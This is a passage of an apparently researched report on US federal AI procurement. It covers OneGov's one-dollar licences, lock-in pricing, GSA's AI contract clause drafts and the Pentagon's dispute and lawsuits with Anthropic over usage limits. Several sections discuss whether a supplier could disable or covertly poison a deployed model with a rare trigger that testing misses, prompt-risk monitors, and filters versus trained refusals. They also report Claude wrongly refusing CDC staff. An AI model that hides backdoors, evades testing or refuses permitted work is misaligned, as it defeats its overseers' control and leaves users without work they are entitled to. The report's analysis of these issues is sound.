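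### Below-cost prices and habit

Ask Sage suspected what the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, calls "buying in". Under FAR 3.501, a company buys in when it makes an offer below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, either by raising the contract price after the award or by overcharging on follow-on contracts. The regulation directs contracting officers to prevent the company from recovering its losses this way and to seek a price commitment that covers as much of the whole programme as is practical, but it does not forbid low prices.

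Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, applied this rule to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. A one-year offer without a published renewal price leaves most of the programme's cost undetermined, which the FAR tells officials to avoid. Tillipman warns that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" and compares the promotional prices to a shop's loss leaders. Agencies see the low price when they buy, but the running costs, dependence on the product and loss of bargaining power appear later.

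Tillipman expects staff to become tied to an AI model by habit rather than by conventional technical lock-in, in which a customer's data or software works only with one supplier's product. Staff can type the same question into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But over a year they learn how a particular model responds, save their projects in it and build office routines around it, while their earlier skills fade. Tillipman admitted to feeling the same attachment, telling a university webinar that having to destroy a personal Claude account full of projects would bring tears. Withdrawing a tool can also push its users towards unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned.

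Tillipman recommends that the government settle the terms while it can still walk away. The paper's proposals include binding renewal prices and public disclosure of each product's lifetime cost.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set their prices planning to overcharge later. A company might accept a loss on a government deal to gain publicity, learn what officials need or stop a rival from becoming the standard choice. Tillipman's argument about leverage holds whatever the motive, because an agency that has come to depend on a product is in a weak bargaining position. The FAR rule, however, is harder to apply without evidence of intent. It is also a weak protection for software, because officials usually judge commercial prices by comparing them with the market rather than examining the supplier's costs.

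### The case for cheap trials

GSA defends the one-dollar licences on the grounds that agencies could try the products before committing to a long purchase. In traditional federal buying, officials have to specify what they need before they have used a product, which works badly for a technology that changes several times a year. A one-dollar trial avoids this problem and costs little if it fails. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, also expected the trials to improve later negotiations, because the companies could base renewal prices on real usage and explain their costs. Agencies had access to several products at once, so they could compare suppliers, and their staff were less likely to all settle on one.

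When it announced a new OpenAI deal in September 2026, GSA (2026) also claimed that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion in total. It attributed roughly $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 for each of them. GSA did not explain in the announcement what it compared the prices with, and the savings figure depends heavily on that choice. If an agency would have bought 2,000 licences at full price but instead got free ones for all 50,000 of its staff, it saved the price of 2,000 licences. Counting 50,000 would assume that the agency would otherwise have bought them all.

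Agencies that would otherwise have paid commercial prices do save money in the first year, but that does not address Tillipman's concern about what they will pay in later years.

### How much extra a locked-in customer will pay

A simple calculation gives a sense of the sums involved. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that an agency has 50,000 users of one AI product, that its next contract will last two years, and that moving to an equally good rival would cost $20 million in retraining, rebuilt workflows and new tests. Let *p* be the amount, per user per year, by which the current supplier's price exceeds the rival's. If the agency cares only about money, it stays as long as the extra price over the whole contract is below the switching cost:

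*p* × 50,000 users × 2 years < $20 million

Dividing both sides by 100,000 gives *p* < $200. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $200 more per user per year than its rival before the agency gains by leaving.

A switching cost of $20 million comes to only $400 per user, which a day of training and disruption could easily use up. If the cost per user stays the same, the agency's size makes no difference. A department with 5,000 users would face a switching cost of $2 million and tolerate the same $200.

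The period the agency uses in its calculation matters more. If it spreads the switching cost over 27 months, the premium it will tolerate falls to about $178 a year. An agency that looks only one year ahead will accept up to $400, and if it repeats the calculation at each renewal, it can pay the equivalent of the full switching cost every year without ever leaving. The two-year premium in this example also adds up to $400 per user, the same as the average saving implied by GSA's figures. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that later prices could cancel a saving of that size without seeming outrageous in any one year.

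The premium can be smaller if a rival pays for the move or offers its own product at a loss, as all three companies did in 2025. It can also be smaller if the agency's staff already use two products, because they have less to relearn. Good export tools make documents and chat histories cheaper to move, but staff still have to change their habits. The calculation also depends on the agency knowing its switching cost, which few agencies have tried to measure.

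### When the offers ended

Only the ChatGPT offer ended on 30 September 2026 as planned. A 27-month agreement replaced it and runs to the end of 2028. Agencies now pay for the tokens they use, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They get 50 per cent off OpenAI's token prices, with no platform fee and no minimum order. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. For an agency with 50,000 users, the fee would have been $9 million a year. The agreement is also open to state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI says it extends access to about 23 million people.

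Anthropic extended its offer by a month. On 27 October, four days before the extension ran out, GSA announced a 40 per cent discount on Claude's token prices, again with no minimum purchase. (FedScoop's reports on the extension give the old Claude price as $1 per user instead of $1 per agency.) Google has kept its $0.47 price for longer. According to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026), it extended the Gemini offer first to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027, and GSA's website showed the second extension two days after the first had expired. GSA also began charging agencies in September for USAi, its own, previously free AI platform (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

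The new deals do not match the most pessimistic forecasts. The discounts are large, and an agency that finds a better product can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without breaking a spending commitment. It can also switch gradually, by giving new tasks to a rival and leaving existing ones in place. OpenAI's 27-month term partly provides the longer price commitment that the FAR recommends.

But GSA announced the new OpenAI terms only 20 days before the old offer ended, which is too little time for agencies to run a competition or retrain a department. The discount is a percentage of a list price that OpenAI sets, and GSA mentioned no ceiling on that price in its announcement. Agencies that paid $1 in 2025 now have to forecast how much their staff will type and how much the model will write back, because bills depend on the number of tokens as well as their price. A newer model that works through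 a problem at greater length can cost more per question even if the price per token falls. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that customers struggle to predict such costs because suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Another firm, Forrester, observed that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

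### GSA's first draft of contract terms

In April 2025, four months before the first one-dollar offer, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to put certain protections into their AI contracts, including safeguards against lock-in. GSA's main response was contract clause 552.239-7001. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies buy commercial products.

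The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The Pentagon was demanding the same freedom from Anthropic at the time. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse" to answer because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms, including those of a model developer that had no contract with the government. A provider's usage policy would therefore have had little force against a federal customer.

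The draft would have banned refusals, but it did not require a company to retrain a model or alter its weights. This was a large technical exception, because a provider can enforce its policies either with filters around the model or by training the model to decline requests. The provider would have had to switch off the filters, but a model trained to refuse could have continued to do so.

GSA also wanted contractors to use "only American AI Systems" and no AI component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. It defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" but did not say what counted as "produced". Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, pointed out that this creates difficulty for products built with open-source components, data from around the world or foreign staff, as most language models are.

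Agencies would have gained several ways to examine what they bought:

- On request, the contractor had to hand over existing documents on how the system made decisions, its known biases and limits, and the methods used to test it.
- The government could run its own automated tests on the live system at any time and keep its test questions secret.
- Where a system searched for sources or worked in several steps, it had to summarise those steps and link to the material it used.
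- The contractor had to report within seven days any change that materially increased bias or weakened safeguards, and make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a replacement model for 30 days before it retired the old one.

The draft did not create a right to see a model's weights or source code, though it did not exclude them either. It called for existing commercial documents and, more broadly, any other information the government needed to monitor the system. An agency's lawyers could have argued that this broader request covered material a company regarded as secret. The right to test would probably have been more useful day to day, since an agency can repeat the same questions after each update and see whether the answers have become worse. If the questions are kept secret, the company cannot train its model on them.

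The draft also required tools to export all government data, including chat histories, in formats that another system could read. This would have lowered the cost of switching by making records easier to move, but it would not have changed the cost of retraining.

### What changed in June

GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on 17 June after strong objections from industry. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts. The first gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose, while the second limited it to the work described in the contract and to features that the company already sold commercially. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, covers the same revision, which also dropped the ban on refusals based on a supplier's policies. The clause's precedence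 over a supplier's terms therefore matters less, because it applies only where the two conflict. If the clause does not mention refusals, a usage policy that permits them still applies.

The American-only rule became a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components were allowed if they posed no security risk.

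The second draft also stated that contractors did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, which settled the ambiguity of the March text in the companies' favour. An agency could still ask for documents about a model's limits and test results, but it could not demand the model itself if those documents were inadequate. The exception has a reasonable purpose, since weights are a developer's most valuable property, anyone who copied them could run the model, and few agencies have the staff or secure machines to study them. A narrower exception could have let a qualified government laboratory inspect the weights under strict controls while keeping them from ordinary purchasing offices.

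### Who answers for someone else's model

Companies still objected to the revised clause. GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, many about contractors' responsibility for models they did not build. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for another firm's model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to reveal intermediate steps.

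Nvidia objected to the June draft because it feared that the clause assigning duties to model developers would shut open models out of federal contracts. The publisher of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, and such a publisher could not sign the required terms. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, also called these duties unworkable, although it welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026).

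Nvidia's argument is the stronger of the two. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines already controls the data and the version, so it gains little from a promise by the publisher. Palantir's complaint is about a real difficulty, because the agency's contract is often with an intermediary. Carahsoft, for example, held the contract for both ChatGPT and Claude, but it resells software from more than 300 companies and knows little about how any one model works. However, if the complaint were accepted in full and the developer had signed nothing with the government, the agency would have nobody to hold responsible and no way to enforce its rights. Making the intermediary responsible at least gives it a reason to obtain the documents and assurances from the developer.

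Letson and colleagues warned that the March terms could keep small, innovative companies out, since a start-up that builds on Claude or ChatGPT has little power to renegotiate terms with Anthropic or OpenAI. Strict conditions meant to protect agencies from dominant suppliers could then leave agencies with fewer alternatives.

### The clause now in force

GSA settled the wording of the clause at the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's purchasing regulations that applies to a whole category of contracts. Officials could use the clause at once, and it took effect on 19 October. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but do not have to. The clause binds contracts that include it, but it is not yet a permanent regulation. Making it permanent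 requires formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. GSA has given no dates for that process and can withdraw the clause until it is complete.

The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. The June draft exempted models inside common products such as word processors, but the final version expressly includes document and productivity tools that use a language model. This correction is important because many officials first encounter AI as a new feature in software they already have.

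Under the final wording, an agency can request documents, including the contractor's testing methods, and run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities. It can suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The contractor still has seven days to report a change that makes the model materially worse. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, even those a user accepts by clicking a button. This matters for cheap and free tools because employees often accept their terms without showing them to a lawyer.

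GSA met several of industry's objections. It applied subcontractor duties only to companies that handle government data, as Nvidia had proposed, and capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system at 25 per cent of the affected order. It also defined open models more carefully. Fully open models are exempt from some requirements on foreign control that contractors must otherwise pass down to their suppliers, but open-weight models are not, presumably because outsiders cannot check what went into them.

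The right to test also has a political side. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas" that a model must not favour. The final clause drops the list of principles and calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but it still lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which it does not define. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use it to reject a supplier whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another campaign group, sees less room for such abuse in the final clause than in the earlier drafts. A government that can test a closed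 model in secret and stop using it at any time can use those powers to protect the public from a bad product, or to press a company to change accurate answers. If the agency kept its tests confidential, outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

### Missing source code and spending records

Agencies lacked access to the source code of much of their AI well before OneGov. In the 2024 federal inventory, a public list of the AI systems that agencies use, they reported having no access to the source code of more than 100 high-impact systems, those that can affect people's rights or safety. Source code could show an official exactly how a system that scores benefit claims by fixed rules reached a decision. It would reveal much less about a language model, whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights. An agency can test either kind of system without the code, but it will find it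 harder to trace the cause of an error or to hire another company to repair the system if the supplier leaves.

That inventory describes government before ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini became available to millions of employees. The one-dollar licences added closed models on a far larger scale. The June draft's exception for source code and weights would have let suppliers sell models without giving agencies access to either. OMB's rules require agencies to assess the impact of high-impact AI. The March draft would have required suppliers to provide the information needed for those assessments, since an agency cannot produce it alone without access to the model's internals.

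Spending records are a poor substitute for a list of the AI systems agencies use. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports significant growth in federal AI contracts, but an analyst who looked only at spending would have missed the spread of chatbots almost entirely. If each of the first 120 OneGov orders had cost a dollar, the government would have paid $120 to make AI available to 3.4 million people. Usage-based prices will make the spending easier to see, but only after staff have come to rely on the tools.

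## Claude on the Pentagon's networks: a dispute over who sets the limits of use

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not remove two limits from its terms for the US military, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. A week later, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed banning such limits in civilian contracts, then dropped the proposal. The Pentagon did not drop its demand that Anthropic remove the limits. The lawsuits that followed have revealed much about what a provider can and cannot do to a closed model once a government is running it.

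### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic makes for national security work and supplies through other companies' platforms. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms included both limits throughout, and officials recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026. The fullest account of this history is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's August ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

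On classified networks, Claude runs inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting platform. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to generate targets and other battlefield intelligence with AI. Google was the main partner but withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. The platform combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web to produce targeting recommendations. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

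The Pentagon therefore relied on two private companies for one function, and some of the rules on its use of Claude were in a commercial agreement between them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that when an intermediary supplies a model, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses it. By then, Claude was proposing targets for the American campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites.

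### From the January directive to the removal order

In autumn 2025 the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, another of its platforms, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

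Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. As Tillipman notes, he also told the department to choose models without "usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military uses. Officials could apply that instruction to filters and trained refusals as well as to contract terms.

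Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

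Trump posted his order the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth went further a little over an hour later, declaring that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men allowed the military up to six months to change over.

The paperwork followed on the next working day, Monday 2 March, when Michael wrote a four-page risk memo. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. The negotiations had continued, and on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

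### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeals court brief. The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign suppliers could plant flaws in military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it, to spy on or degrade it. A designation keeps the company out of contracts for those systems. Before making one, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell the relevant congressional committees which measures he considered.

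The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified as section 4713 of title 41. It defines the risk similarly, but the threat may come from "any person", not only an adversary. A company notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, challenging the section 3252 designation and Trump's order before Lin in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation before the D.C. Circuit.

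Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that she entered final judgment on 27 August and cancelled the designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had violated due process by giving the company no notice and no chance to respond. She relied on D.C. Circuit precedents for this finding, including an August decision that the Pentagon had to hear from Hesai, which it had labelled a Chinese military company.

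Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not committing sabotage. She also found procedural failures. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors' dealings with the company. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude.

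The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, sided with the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Katsas, writing for both, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by itself or its contractors, posed a risk the law covers. He also held that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution.

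Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the wording as it stands would support the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the oral argument in May.

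| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where the challenge began | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin cancelled the designation on 27 August 2026 | The panel upheld the designation, 2-1, on 25 September 2026 |
| Appeals | The government appealed against the March injunction, and the parties paused that appeal to await the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

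Both outcomes can stand because each court ruled on a different order under a different law. In practice the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, a far narrower restriction than Hegseth announced in February. Contractors may use Claude for their other customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it. GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform on 27 February but announced a new discount on it in October. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that government lawyers told Lin that, even under section 3252, a contractor could have used an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system.

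The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because both considered the same constitutional rights. They differ partly over what caused the designation. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the impetus, while Lin concluded that the main cause was Anthropic's public criticism. If the refusal alone had caused the designation, the claim of retaliation for speech would be much weaker.

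Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words indicate which threats it had in mind. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the petition. The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take this case too. The case was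 still open in mid-November.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael feared most that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation. In his memo, he warned that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour if it felt the military had crossed the limits the company had set, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Lin's August order contains no evidence that Anthropic could do this and considerable evidence that it could not. In declarations to the court, two Anthropic executives said the company has no access to the model after handing it to the department or a prime contractor. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights do not change by themselves. To change them, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud companies test before the department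 decides whether to install it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic had the most to gain from these statements, but the Pentagon, which controls the networks and could have contradicted them, offered no evidence against them. Michael had told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions.

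The two limits were therefore purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them and would have learned of a violation, such as an agency using Claude to monitor Americans, only if somebody told it. It could then have objected or refused to supply the next version, but the copy already on the Pentagon's machines would have kept working.

Anthropic had more technical power before deployment, when it trained the model. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

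The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. She answered that the department tests every version and chooses when to install it, and that any AI supplier could poison its model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason to single the company out.

Katsas and Rao gave more weight to the model's opacity. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May argument, and Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. That description fits every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead, so opacity alone cannot justify excluding one supplier. Lin's reliance on testing also has a weakness, because the department tests Claude with prompts that resemble expected uses and might miss a flaw deliberately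 hidden behind a rare trigger. The outcome then depends on whether officials had reason to suspect Anthropic of planting such a flaw. Apart from the contract dispute and the press statements, their main evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Before the department acted, Amodei had assured it that the company had no objection to that use.

### The customer's case and the supplier's case

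A commander cannot plan around software whose supplier may object during an operation. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but to an officer under fire it would feel like asking a private company for permission. Written limits do not remove the problem, because somebody has to interpret them. If a ship's defences shoot down incoming aircraft without a human decision, for example, the navy and its supplier could disagree about whether this is lethal autonomous warfare. Unlike Amodei, Hegseth answers to an elected president and to Congress. And if every supplier could attach its own list of forbidden uses, the military's rules would depend on which software it was using.

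The supplier's case starts with the freedom any company has to decline a sale. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology case by case. It declined two uses in advance and in writing. A developer also knows things about its product that the buyer does not, and Amodei presented the limits as a judgement about how these models behave and fail. Similarly, an engine manufacturer can refuse to certify its product for a certain altitude without claiming authority over the air force. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits since 2024 while praising Claude, and it could turn to other companies.

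Both sides can be right, because their positions conflict only if they must keep working together. Either may refuse the other's terms and end the relationship. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department chose a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. A quick parting would also have been difficult for the military. Hegseth considered forcing the company to supply Claude, and in the post condemning Anthropic he declared that it would keep serving the department for up to six months.

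### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. GSA and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access at once, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no ready list of what relied on the model. Much of the agencies' use was through chat, which an administrator can block centrally.

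The military was still using Claude in operations in Iran when Hegseth announced the designation, according to reports cited by Tillipman. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on the model so heavily that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. At the end of July, the Pentagon was still removing Anthropic's technology from its networks, MeriTalk reported. The 180-day period ended at the start of September.

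In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They reported that it was relying more on OpenAI's models but struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. Two of the press reports they cite for that struggle date from March, so the evidence is better for the first weeks than for the autumn. The Pentagon has not said publicly how many systems it has converted.

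A model inside Maven is harder to replace than a chat licence for several reasons. A new model needs approval for classified work. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, three times as long as Hegseth allowed, although a rival that already holds a clearance can move faster. Engineers must also retest every tool that used Claude's answers, and the Pentagon depends on Palantir to change the platform, which it rents. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain such systems itself, starting with the data that feeds them. They accept that this would be costly and less efficient at first.

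The dispute also hurt contractors. Trade associations told Lin that their members' contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen, and that some members would have to re-engineer products that contained Anthropic's technology. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

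### The agreements that followed

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company has disclosed only part of the agreement's wording, and Tillipman has published a close analysis of that part.

The OpenAI agreement allows any lawful use and cites existing law and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the terms. The public cannot check how that would work without the full text. After a backlash from users and AI company employees, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for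 domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves to the customer. An analyst asks the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts from phone location data that the Pentagon has bought, and the answer includes the names of two hundred Americans the analyst did not set out to watch. The Pentagon's lawyers would decide whether this was intentional, whether the applicable laws allowed it, and whether it counted as surveillance, which the published wording does not define. OpenAI could disagree, but usually only afterwards. Anthropic's limit would have left the Pentagon less discretion, because it did not depend on what the law allowed. But someone would still have had to decide when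 surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and Anthropic could not have seen the query.

OpenAI says it has kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, it controls access to them, and it can run and update its own filters and check for itself whether the military respects its limits. If so, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that could not interrupt a deployed model with one that might be able to. Tillipman believes the Pentagon accepted the deal because it removes the risk of a shutdown during an operation. The contract may deny OpenAI the right to shut off the service, but a company that controls access to a cloud service normally has the technical means to do so.

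It is also unclear what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the department would want the filter removed. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI therefore keeps its technical control only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it, and the Pentagon could more easily stop doing so if OpenAI had a strong competitor.

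Much less is public about the other agreements. Press reports in April described a classified AI deal between Google and the Pentagon. According to Toh and Mullins, the deals with Anthropic's rivals appear to give the military more control over how it uses their models. The best-known description of xAI's deal is a prediction by Altman, a competitor, that xAI would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. His prediction is not reliable evidence of what xAI signed.

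### Contracts in place of legislation

Tillipman rejects the choice between the Pentagon and the company. She objects to "regulation by contract", in which private negotiations settle questions about surveillance and lethal force that belong to Congress and the courts. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without telling anyone else. The public learned of OpenAI's surveillance amendment from its chief executive's post on X.

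Contract law also gives a supplier little power to stop a use it objects to. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and claim compensation afterwards, perhaps years later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible type of deal not covered by the main purchasing rules or the standard disputes procedure. Such a deal may have no protections unless the parties write them in. OpenAI has not said which type of agreement it signed, so outsiders cannot tell what it could do if the Pentagon broke the terms.

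The Pentagon maintains that the law already sets the limits, which is reassuring only if the law is adequate. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance is not, because legislators wrote it before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people. Congress could settle the point with a statute that applied to every supplier and outlasted any one contract. But legislation is slow, its definitions become outdated, and a majority could vote to permit the uses that Anthropic refused. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit beyond existing law, and it lasts only until the Pentagon finds a more willing supplier.

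Congress would also need to know what the military has agreed to. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he had considered before excluding Anthropic. Lin found that he sent six identical letters that did not discuss such measures, and that Congress did not ask for more. The letters, Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei became public because Anthropic sued and the government filed its records on the public court docket. There is no comparable public record of the agreements to replace Claude.

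## Computing power: public help for AI companies and priority access for governments

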